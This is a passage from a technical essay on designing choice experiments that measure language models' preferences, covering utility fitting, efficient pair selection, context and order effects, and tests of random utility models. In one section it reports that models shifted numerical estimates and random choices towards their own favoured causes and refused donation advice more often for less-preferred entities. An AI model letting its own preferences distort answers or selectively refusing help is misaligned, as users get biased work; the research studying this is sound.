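Mazeika and colleagues found that in the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Larger models' choices also fit a utility scale better, as measured by how often the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in held-out pairs. Any probit model, correlated or not, predicts that the outcome with the higher mean utility will be chosen more often. High accuracy therefore shows that the means are in roughly the right order, but not that the utilities are independent.

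There is some evidence that a language model's utilities for different outcomes are not independent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which included judging jokes and moral dilemmas. In nearly all cases, the win rates were inconsistent with one score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and a difficult factual task. If a model switches between several rankings from call to call, the utilities of outcomes that do well in the same ranking will rise and fall together.

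Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from correlated noise. Their test also doesn't rule out independent utilities with unequal variances. For example, if one outcome has a slightly higher mean utility than another but a much larger variance, it will beat a weak third outcome less often than the other does, which violates the condition they tested.

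### Which pairs to ask about

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them ten times would take over 1.2 million calls per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask about a subset:

1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, find those whose fitted means are closest and whose outcomes have been in the fewest comparisons so far.
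3. Ask about a random batch of the pairs that rank low on both measures, loosening the thresholds if there are too few.
4. Refit the utilities and repeat.

They report that this predicts choices more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries. Both parts of the rule resemble D-optimal selection, because a comparison is hard to predict when the two means are close, and an outcome with few comparisons usually has an imprecise utility. But the number of comparisons doesn't show how well they connect the outcomes.

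Suppose there are eight outcomes, each with a variance of 1. The experimenter has compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and has compared E, F, G and H in a similar loop. Only one pair, A and E, links the two loops. Each of these nine pairs has ten answers. The fitted means are 0 for C, 0.2 for B and D, 0.4 for A and E, 0.6 for F and H, and 0.8 for G. The table shows the effect of asking ten questions about a new pair.

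| New pair | Difference in means | Determinant multiplied by | Standard error of the difference between C and G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| B and F | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| C and G | 0.8 | **3.7** | **0.51** |

Every outcome in these three pairs has been in two comparisons, so the number of comparisons doesn't distinguish between the pairs. With tight thresholds, the rule in *Utility Engineering* chooses B and D, or F and H, because their means are equal. The D-optimal rule chooses C and G, a comparison that is a little easier to predict but adds a second link between the loops. Bottlenecks like this single link are unlikely if the random starting set includes several comparisons per outcome, so the loss from using the *Utility Engineering* rule may be small in practice.

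Another drawback of favoring pairs with close mean utilities is that pairs with equal means give no information about the variances, which the model also has to estimate. A pair gives the most information about the standard deviation of its utility difference when the outcome with the higher mean utility is chosen about 94% of the time. A D-optimal design for both means and variances would therefore include some pairs with clearly different means as well as close ones.

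*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing every variance at 1. It also assumes independent utilities. The study samples about 12,500 of the 124,750 pairs of 500 concepts, in five rounds that each give every concept five new partners. It then uses the fitted utilities to predict how decisive the model's choices would be across all the pairs. If some utilities are correlated, the predictions for similar concepts may be wrong, even if the means are accurate.

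### What a sparse design could save

*How AI Systems Think About Education* asked GPT-5.1 about every pair of 144 scenarios. The study wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 answered each of the 10,296 pairwise questions ten times, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 calls. The study then fitted the same independent probit model as Mazeika and colleagues.

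Asking about every pair makes it easy to look for preference cycles, but estimating the utilities alone takes fewer pairs. Each scenario appears in 1,430 answers. The table compares the full design with two smaller ones, assuming independent utilities with a variance of 1 and a respondent who is close to indifferent. The last column gives the win rate at which the difference between two scenarios reaches two standard errors.

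| Design | Calls | Standard error of a utility difference | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, ten answers each | 102,960 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Every pair, one answer each | 10,296 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Ten random partners per scenario, ten answers each | 7,200 | 0.27 | 65% |

The last design uses 7% of the calls. If the mean utilities have a standard deviation of 2 across the scenarios, its estimates would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the true values. They would be accurate enough to rank the scenarios or compare them with expert opinion, but not to detect small differences between two similar scenarios.

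Asking about pairs of similarly attractive scenarios could cut the number of calls by up to another half. With the same spread of utilities, the system chooses the better scenario 85% of the time in an average pair, and a question about a random pair gives about half as much information as one about two equally attractive scenarios.

Lambert estimates that a call costs at most one cent. At that price, the exhaustive study would cost about $1,000 and the sparse one $72, and few researchers would redesign an experiment to save $900. But asking 23 models about every pair of 500 outcomes, ten times each, would take 29 million calls and cost up to $287,000. Repeating the measurement for different languages, personas or stages of training would also multiply the calls and the cost.

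Reasoning also makes each question more expensive. In an early study of this kind, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain its thinking before choosing. The longer answers cost so much that Goli and Singh collected only ten per condition.

### How a model differs from a human respondent

A language model has no memory of earlier calls unless the experimenter includes them in the prompt. Goli and Singh reset the conversation for every question, so one answer couldn't influence the next. The model also doesn't get tired, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping surveys short and choice sets small.

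Larger choice sets may be more worthwhile with a model than with a person. The instructions in the question from *Utility Engineering* take 28 words, so if each outcome takes about ten words plus its label, a question with a triple is only 23% longer than one with a pair. By the earlier calculations for three two-level attributes at indifference, a triple provides 13% more information than a pair if utilities are independent and 69% more if shared attributes cancel. The case for triples therefore depends on correlation even with a model, because the gain in information exceeds the added length only in the second case.

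The experimenter can also control how random a model's answers are, which is not possible with a human rater. When the model answers with a single letter, a temperature of $T$ divides the log odds between the two letters by $T$. If the log odds are 6 at a temperature of 1, the model picks the less preferred outcome about once in 400 calls. At a temperature of 2 it does so about once in 21 calls, and each answer gives 4.6 times as much information about the original log odds. The method works less well if the model reasons before answering, because the temperature then changes the reasoning too.

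Mazeika and colleagues found that mean utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99 in the two models they checked. But *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an experiment on how models choose hotels, warns that the sizes of logit weights from different models or temperatures aren't comparable because the amount of noise differs. It therefore reports how much each attribute changes a hotel's probability of being chosen.

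With some models, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* did. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.76, one call is enough to measure it, while estimating it from sampled answers with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,800 calls.

Reading probabilities also changes which design is best. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the D-optimal formula represents the randomness of a single answer, which is now gone. The remaining errors come from the wording of the question and from choices that don't fit the utility model. If these errors in the log odds are about the same size for every pair, Scheid and colleagues' shortcut of leaving out $p(1-p)$ gives the best design.

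Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, can try to predict its utilities for outcomes they never asked about. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes fitting utilities to choices among 10,000 tasks, then training a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict those utilities. The tasks form about 50 million pairs, but the number of weights in the probe depends only on the number of activations. Researchers could therefore use the D-optimal methods for reward models to choose which pairs to compare.

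A probe might predict a model's preferences well only because it detects that a task is a math problem and the model happens to like math problems. One way to check is to change the model's preferences and see whether the probe still predicts them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the activations of two models that continued to track their preferences when prompts changed those preferences.

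When a reward model scores each response separately, the experimenter can compare responses by subtracting their scores and doesn't need a choice experiment. Choice design is useful only when the system gives choices instead of scores, or when its evaluation of one option may depend on the others.

### Outcomes built from attributes

The studies above give each outcome its own utility, so they don't show which properties of an outcome matter. One way to find out is to describe the outcomes afterwards and see which features predict the choices. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) did this for items such as names and numbers. Many of the features were strongly correlated, which made it hard to tell whether a feature affected the choice or just tended to appear alongside one that did. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the outcomes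 from attributes and varying each attribute independently.

Researchers have already run such experiments on language models, sometimes to simulate people. In *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024), the prompt specifies which kind of consumer the model should imitate. Goli and Singh also tested whether models could stand in for human respondents. They offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, with 63 combinations of delay and interest rate. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the size of the later reward, so no design could estimate a trade-off between the two from such choices.

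*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured language models' own tendencies when choosing hotel rooms for a user. Seven attributes, including the view, the floor and the price, gave 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 questions. They fitted a logit model to the choices and divided each attribute's weight by the weight on price to find how much the language model would pay for it. The amount of noise does not affect this ratio. The three larger models gave usable results and were generally willing to pay more than the human guests in an earlier study. Several smaller models often chose whichever room came first or appeared to prefer higher prices.

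Random pairing is inefficient under the logit model because two random rooms share the same view half the time and their prices are often close. For an indifferent respondent, the 240 random pairs are about 43% efficient, so roughly 100 well-chosen pairs would give the same precision.

These experiments used a temperature of 0, though, so asking the same question twice normally gives the same answer. If a model's choices followed a weighted sum of attributes perfectly, the logit likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, and there would be no best estimate. For such a model, a better method would be to adjust the price of the room with a harbour view after each answer, halving the range of possible values each time. Seven questions would narrow a range HK$1,600 wide to one HK$12.50 wide.

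Reusens and colleagues decided against a mixed logit model, which lets weights vary, because each set of answers came from a single model with fixed settings. But a single respondent's weights can also vary from one occasion to the next. In a language model, changes in the prompt could cause this variation. In their results, willingness to pay rose when the prompt described a business traveller and fell when it described a student on a budget.

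#### A correlated-utility design

None of these experiments chose its questions with a correlated-utility design, but describing outcomes by their attributes would make one possible. For example, each outcome could be a charitable grant with three two-level attributes: whether it helps children or adults, whether it helps them now or in ten years, and whether it carries the name of the model's developer. A fourth attribute, the number of people helped, can serve the same purpose as price in a consumer survey. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility often rose with the logarithm of a quantity, so the design could use the logarithm of this number.

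This model has four mean weights. With ten possible numbers of people, the usual method would treat the grants as 80 separate outcomes with 158 parameters.

Under Model II, in which shared attributes cancel, the best triple contains two opposite grants, which differ in all three two-level attributes, and a middle grant, which differs from one opposite in two attributes and from the other in one. The middle grant helps more people than either opposite. Suppose the mean weight on the logarithm of the number of people helped is 0.5, the other mean weights are zero, and the utility difference between the opposites has a standard deviation of 1. The middle grant should then help nearly five times as many people as the opposite it differs from in two attributes, and about 2.6 times as many as the other. If the weight on the number of people doesn't fluctuate, the AI system is expected to choose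 the middle grant about 66% of the time.

The experimenter would first have to check that shared attributes do cancel, using a pilot like the one described earlier for written answers.

The experimenter would also have to decide what to vary between calls. If the prompt is always the same and the model answers with one letter, the only randomness comes from sampling that letter, so there is no reason to expect the utilities of similar grants to be correlated. Correlation is more likely if the prompts vary in wording or persona, or if the model reasons before it answers. A study of the model's average preferences across many situations should therefore sample those situations deliberately, and the covariances would then describe how its preferences change between them.

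A model's beliefs can also affect its answers. It may prefer a grant with the developer's name because it expects such grants to be better managed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues deal with this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fitting a choice model to both. In the grant experiment, it might be enough to tell the model that every grant will achieve its described effect.

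### Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour

Fitted utilities predict a model's behaviour best when the behaviour resembles the original questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models on 72 entities to which a user might donate. They asked about all 2,556 pairs five times, then measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations:

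| Behaviour | Relationship with the measured preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | Rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions when a correct answer earns a donation | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear relationship in two |
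| Success on complex agentic tasks | No relationship found |

The high correlations in the first two rows aren't surprising, because recommending a donation is close to stating a preference. The lower rows are a harder test, because they require the quality of the model's work to vary with who benefits.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with writing tasks. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own utility scale. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the text with the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when asked, since texts written after a direct appeal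 for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no stated cause, so harmful outcomes did have an effect. The study found no sign that larger utility differences had more effect, but the outcomes in three of the four subject areas were human or animal lives saved. A model may therefore distinguish between good and bad causes without working harder for the good causes it ranks highest.

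Other work shows that preferences can influence answers when they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate above or below some threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree in the direction that would trigger the donation. When a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, several models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer if they favoured the recipient.

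Betley and colleagues inferred some of these values from the behaviour, so their results don't show how well a fitted utility scale would have predicted that behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly by fitting preferences to answers about hypothetical choices and using them to predict the last round of several games. The most consistent errors concerned how much money the model would earn for itself.

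More precise utilities won't close these gaps, so an experimenter who wants to predict behaviour should spend part of the budget on observing it. Efficient design could save the most here. In the writing study, each of the 8,400 comparisons required two texts and six judgments. If utility affects effort in proportion to the difference between outcomes, and utilities are normally distributed, taking outcomes from the top and bottom tenths of the scale instead of the top and bottom thirds would give about 2.4 times as much information per comparison.

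## Whether AI choices fit a random utility model

Allowing correlated utilities relaxes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the model still makes the more basic assumption that the other options in a choice set affect an option's chance of being chosen without changing its utility. If an AI system's choices violate this assumption, a D-optimal design may give precise estimates of utilities that change from one choice set to the next.

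### What every random utility model rules out

Under any random utility model, adding an option to a choice set can't raise the probability that the respondent chooses any of the existing options. This property, which economists call regularity, is commonly seen as the weakest form of rational choice, according to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026).

Whenever A has the highest utility among A, B and C, it also has the highest utility among A and B alone. A's share of choices from the triple therefore can't be larger than its share from the pair, however the utilities are correlated. This also limits the influence of unpopular options. If C wins 1% of the choices from the triple, adding C to the pair can lower the shares of A and B by at most one percentage point each.

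Correlation can explain why a new option takes most of its share from similar options, but it can't explain the attraction effect. Consumer researchers have found that adding a decoy can make the option that beats it more popular. Suppose respondents split evenly between a detailed answer and a brief one, and the experimenter adds a decoy that is slightly longer and slightly less detailed than the detailed answer, and so worse on both counts. With highly correlated utilities, the decoy hardly ever wins and the even split remains. If the detailed answer's share rose to 60% instead, no random utility model could account for it.

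One possible explanation is that people give an option credit for its rank on each attribute, as in the choice rule described in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026). The decoy moves the brief answer from second to third on detail, but the detailed answer stays second on brevity. The detailed answer therefore gains on the brief one, although neither has changed.

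Differences in taste alone can't produce the attraction effect. An option's share in a pool of respondents is the average of its shares among the members, so the pool can break regularity only if some members do. In a two-person example from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), adding a third option raises one option's share from 20% to 30% for one person and from 70% to 80% for the other, so its pooled share rises from 45% to 55%. The same reasoning applies to a language model that switches between personas, as long as the mix of personas stays the same.

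Pairwise choices alone provide another test. In any ranking of A, B and C, at most two of these three statements are true: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Under a random utility model, the three win rates therefore can't add up to more than 2. Win rates of two-thirds each add up to exactly 2, so a random utility model can produce them, although a correlated probit can't. No random utility model can produce win rates of 80% each.

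### The Jev experiment

Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested it with 299,463 calls in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code beforehand. The four main experiments cost $6.79.

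The tasks were classifying bank customers' queries, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. For each text, the researchers measured the log-odds of the right label against the strongest wrong label, then added a third label and measured them again. They analysed the change in log-odds for the 647 texts on which both original labels got at least 5% of the probability in a preliminary run.

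Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so even a third label with no effect would appear to shift the log-odds. To correct for this, the researchers ran every choice set twice. If $d$ is the observed shift, and $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the differences between repeated runs with two and three labels, then

$$d^2-\frac{n_2^2+n_3^2}{2}$$

equals the square of the true shift on average. The table gives the root-mean-square shift for the banking and assistant data, the average shift with its direction, and how often Jev's top answer changed on the banking data.

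| Added label | Size of shift | Average shift towards the right label | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 | 14.7% |

Every added label moved the odds by more than the random variation between calls. A shift of 0.3 in log-odds would change a probability of 70% to 63% or 76%.

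The average shifts resemble those that correlated utilities would produce. Adding a label similar to the wrong one lowered the wrong label's probability, which helped the right label. The attraction effect would have raised the wrong label's probability, and the researchers found no sign of it. However, the added labels were only similar to the originals, whereas a true decoy is clearly worse than one of them.

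The paraphrase plays the role of the blue bus. When Rajput and colleagues added it, the right label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 0.49. The average probability was 0.124 for the paraphrase and 0.236 for the original wording, so the paraphrase had about a third of their combined share instead of half. A correlated probit can reproduce these averages if the utilities of the two wordings have a correlation of about 0.96 and the paraphrase has a slightly lower mean utility.

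But no random utility model can explain the shifts on individual texts. The unrelated topic took at most 0.1% of the probability. Under regularity, adding such an unpopular option can shift the log-odds between the original labels by at most about 0.01 if both start with at least 10%. On texts where the wrong label had at least 10%, labels other than the paraphrase still shifted the log-odds by 0.21 to 0.30. Jev therefore seems to break regularity on many individual texts, in directions that mostly cancel out. The researchers leave a direct test of regularity to future work.

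The distortion also grew with the number of options. When the extra options were unrelated labels, the shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. But adding up to 128 other questions to the same call made almost no difference, so an experimenter could send Jev many choice sets at once.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label made its score almost independent of the other labels. But choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list.

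The researchers ran two other models for comparison. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, so it should satisfy IIA by design. Its log-odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's probability, much as the logit model predicts. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a language model that reads all the options in its prompt, and its log-odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. A reward model that scores each response separately is like Kev-4B in this respect, while an AI judge that reads several responses together is more like Qwen.

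This experiment tested classification, not preference. Each text had a right answer, and an extra label may change how a model interprets the question or the other labels. The results show that a model's choices can depend on the whole list, but they don't show how much this happens when the model chooses between outcomes it values.

### Preferences between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used D-optimal pairs to test the preferences of twelve language models. Buchanan and Foster asked the models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. They built the design one pair at a time from thousands of candidates, selecting 680 pairs for the seven open-weight models and 400 for the five commercial ones, and presented every pair in both orders.

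The fitted utility was the expected return minus a penalty for risk. All twelve models were risk averse. For the open-weight models, whose log-odds the researchers could read directly, this utility explained 89 to 98% of the variation in log-odds across pairs.

The utilities were much less stable when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than both of the others. They measured stability with an index that equals 1 if the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stay the same, and falls towards 0 as those odds change. The table shows the index for six models and the approximate change in odds it implies. The last column is the change in log-odds divided by the model's weight on expected return.

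| Model | IIA index | Odds multiplied or divided by | Equivalent change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 15 | 1.8 percentage points |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.32 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The index depends on how strongly a model responds to any change in the options. Llama has the best index of the twelve models, but its log-odds also hardly move when returns change. Relative to the strength of each model's preferences, the third portfolio affects Llama more than it affects Gemma 4, which has the worst index. If the models seldom chose the inferior portfolio, changes in the odds as large as Gemma 4's also violate regularity.

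The researchers also offered pairs of identical portfolios. In nine of the twelve models, the average split between the two labels was more lopsided than 95 to 5. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this sensitivity to position also makes the odds between two options unstable when a third is added. However, the correlation between the two indices across the twelve models is only 0.24, so position probably explains only part of this instability.

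### Order and wording

The order in which two texts appear can decide which one an AI system picks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, in 24 to 53% of pairs they chose the same position both times, and so picked a different summary.

The effect of position varies a lot between tasks. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to dilemmas about cultural values. The responses rotated through all ten positions, and the first position produced up to 16% of a response's wins, compared with 10% expected by chance. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a stronger preference for early options in large sets. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), humans favoured particular positions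 in a randomly ordered list more than most AI agents did.

Wording can also change preferences. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had twelve models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Some of this may be reasonable, because a user who wants to replace something "without overpaying" has said what matters to them. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify.

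A model's chosen answer can hide these effects. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the gamble's average probability by 34 percentage points, but Jev still chose the certain outcome 97% of the time. In a new version of the problem, the same change lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. In another task, Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when it came second, but 65.6% when it came first.

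#### Whether scale and reasoning help

Larger models and more reasoning reduce position bias most when a question has a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer between four positions in a general knowledge test. With worked examples in the prompt, this changed the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by up to 57 percentage points, but that of GPT-5.2 by only 2. The position barely affected models that reasoned at length, although the accuracy of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning varied by 21 points in Chinese.

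The evidence is more mixed for judgments and preferences. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found less bias in larger models. But Sun and colleagues found that the largest Gemma 3 model they tested was about three times as sensitive to framing as the smallest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning weakened a tendency to choose the last option. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave models increasing reasoning budgets and found no reliable reduction in six biases, including framing. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning increased the effect of framing in two of the four models they tested with and without it.

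Reasoning before choosing can make a model's pairwise choices less consistent with one another. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), AI judges were more accurate when they reasoned before comparing two texts, but their rankings were more intransitive. A model that reasons first may focus on different considerations for different pairs.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with order and wording held fixed, and the inconsistent win rates described earlier remained for every model and task. Some of the inconsistencies came from confusion about particular items. The dominant ranking they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st by population among 50 cities, but two other inferred rankings placed it third. A random utility model can represent this kind of switching because the language model still follows some ranking on each call.

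### What these failures do to a D-optimal design

An order effect biases the estimates if the analyst averages win rates over the two orders. Suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and coming first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. A wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, which averages to 55%. The logit estimate from that average is 0.2, a fifth of the true difference.

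Adding a position term to the choice model removes this bias. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for a language model's choices and compares the fitted model with one that predicts choices from order alone. If the design shows every pair in both orders, estimating the position term barely reduces precision when the options are about equally good. However, the position effect makes answers more predictable, so each one gives less information. With a position advantage of 3, an answer about two equally good options gives only 18% of the usual information, so the experiment needs more than five times as many calls. Reading the log-odds directly avoids these extra calls, and averaging them over the two orders gives the correct difference of 1.

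Sensitivity to wording creates uncertainty that asking more questions in the same wordings can't reduce. If a weight has a standard deviation of $\tau$ across reasonable wordings and the experimenter uses five of them, the standard error of its average can't fall below $\tau/\sqrt5$, however many calls the experiment makes. Spreading the calls over many wordings is therefore better than repeating a few. Sun and colleagues also found that framing had the largest effects on close choices. D-optimal designs often favour such choices, so they may produce an unusually high proportion of unstable answers.

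When preferences form a cycle, the choice of questions can determine the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A model fitted only to comparisons of A with B and B with C will rank A first and C last, with A's utility 1.39 above C's. A model fitted only to comparisons of B with C and C with A will rank B first and A last. Both models fit their own data perfectly, and more answers to the same questions would only make their contradictory estimates look more certain.

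If utilities depend on the choice set, estimates from triples may not apply to pairs or larger sets. The D-optimal calculation doesn't account for this, so it may favor triples for their extra information even when the experimenter needs the weights for pairs. An experimenter who wants to predict choices from a particular kind of set should therefore include sets of that kind in the experiment.

### Building checks into the design

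The most efficient design is often the worst for detecting that its model is wrong. With two unknown utilities and two pairs, as in the three-item chain, the logit model fits any answers exactly. Testing the model requires more distinct choice sets than parameters. An experimenter who reserves a tenth of the questions for checks and divides the rest optimally keeps at least 90% efficiency.

| Check | Expected result under a stable random utility model | Response to a failure |
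|---|---|---|
| Show a set in other orders | The same win rates | Add a position term |
| Repeat a set in other words | The same win rates | Sample many wordings and report the variation |
| Add an exact copy to a pair | The other option keeps its share, if copies have equal utility | Estimate how strongly copies are correlated |
| Add a decoy to a pair | Neither original option gains | Let utilities depend on the set |
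| Compare three options in a loop | Win rates around the loop add up to at most 2 | Don't summarize the choices with one scale |
| Leave some triples out of the fit | The fitted model predicts their shares | Compare independent, correlated and set-dependent models |

A triple must be shown in at least three orders for each option to appear once in every position. Showing all six orders is better if an option's neighbours might also affect the choice.

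The experimenter should also repeat some sets with the same order and wording. The variation between these answers shows how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce. Without correcting for this variation, Rajput and colleagues would have overestimated how much the added labels changed Jev's probabilities. If a model's answers never vary at the chosen settings, any discrepancy is systematic.

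The decoy test needs about 200 calls with the pair and 200 with the triple to detect a rise from 50% to 60% at two standard errors, and is worth running with several decoys. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an earlier finding that instruction-tuned models show the attraction effect, so its absence in Jev may not extend to other models.

### Models with explicit context effects

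If the checks fail, the analyst can let each option's utility depend on the rest of the set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of option $j$ in choice set $S$ as

$$u_j(S)=v_j+\sum_{k}v_{jk}+\sum_{k<l}v_{jkl}+\cdots$$

where $k$ and $l$ are other options in the set. A decoy $k$ that makes $j$ more attractive has a positive $v_{jk}$, and a similar option that makes it less attractive has a negative one. The terms with two other options can represent the compromise effect, in which an option gains because it lies between two extremes. With all the terms included, the softmax of these utilities can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, so no data could contradict the model. *DeepHalo* is a neural network that lets the analyst limit how many other options can interact.

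Keeping only the effects of single options still leaves many parameters. The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) has $n(n-1)-1$ parameters for $n$ options. With three options, it has five parameters, and the three pairs and one triple give only five independent probabilities. Testing the model therefore requires at least four options. For the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, it would have 249,499 parameters, about twice as many as an unrestricted correlated probit.

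Attributes make the problem manageable. In the linear context logit from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), the weights on an option's attributes $x_j$ change with the set's average attributes $\bar x_S$:

$$u_j(S)=x_j^\top(\theta+A\bar x_S)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the basic weights and $A$ contains the context effects. In an example about restaurants, diners care less about fast service and more about the wine list when the restaurants on offer are expensive. Four attributes require 4 basic weights and 16 context effects.

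The utility is still a weighted sum, with products of attributes as extra terms, so the logit information matrix and the D-optimal criterion apply without change, but the best questions are different. If two options differ in every two-level attribute, with levels coded as +1 and −1, each attribute averages to zero over the pair, and the pair gives no information about $A$. Pairs that match on some attributes can show how one attribute changes the weight on another. Learning how a two-level attribute changes its own weight requires a larger set, such as a triple in which two options have one level and the third has the other.
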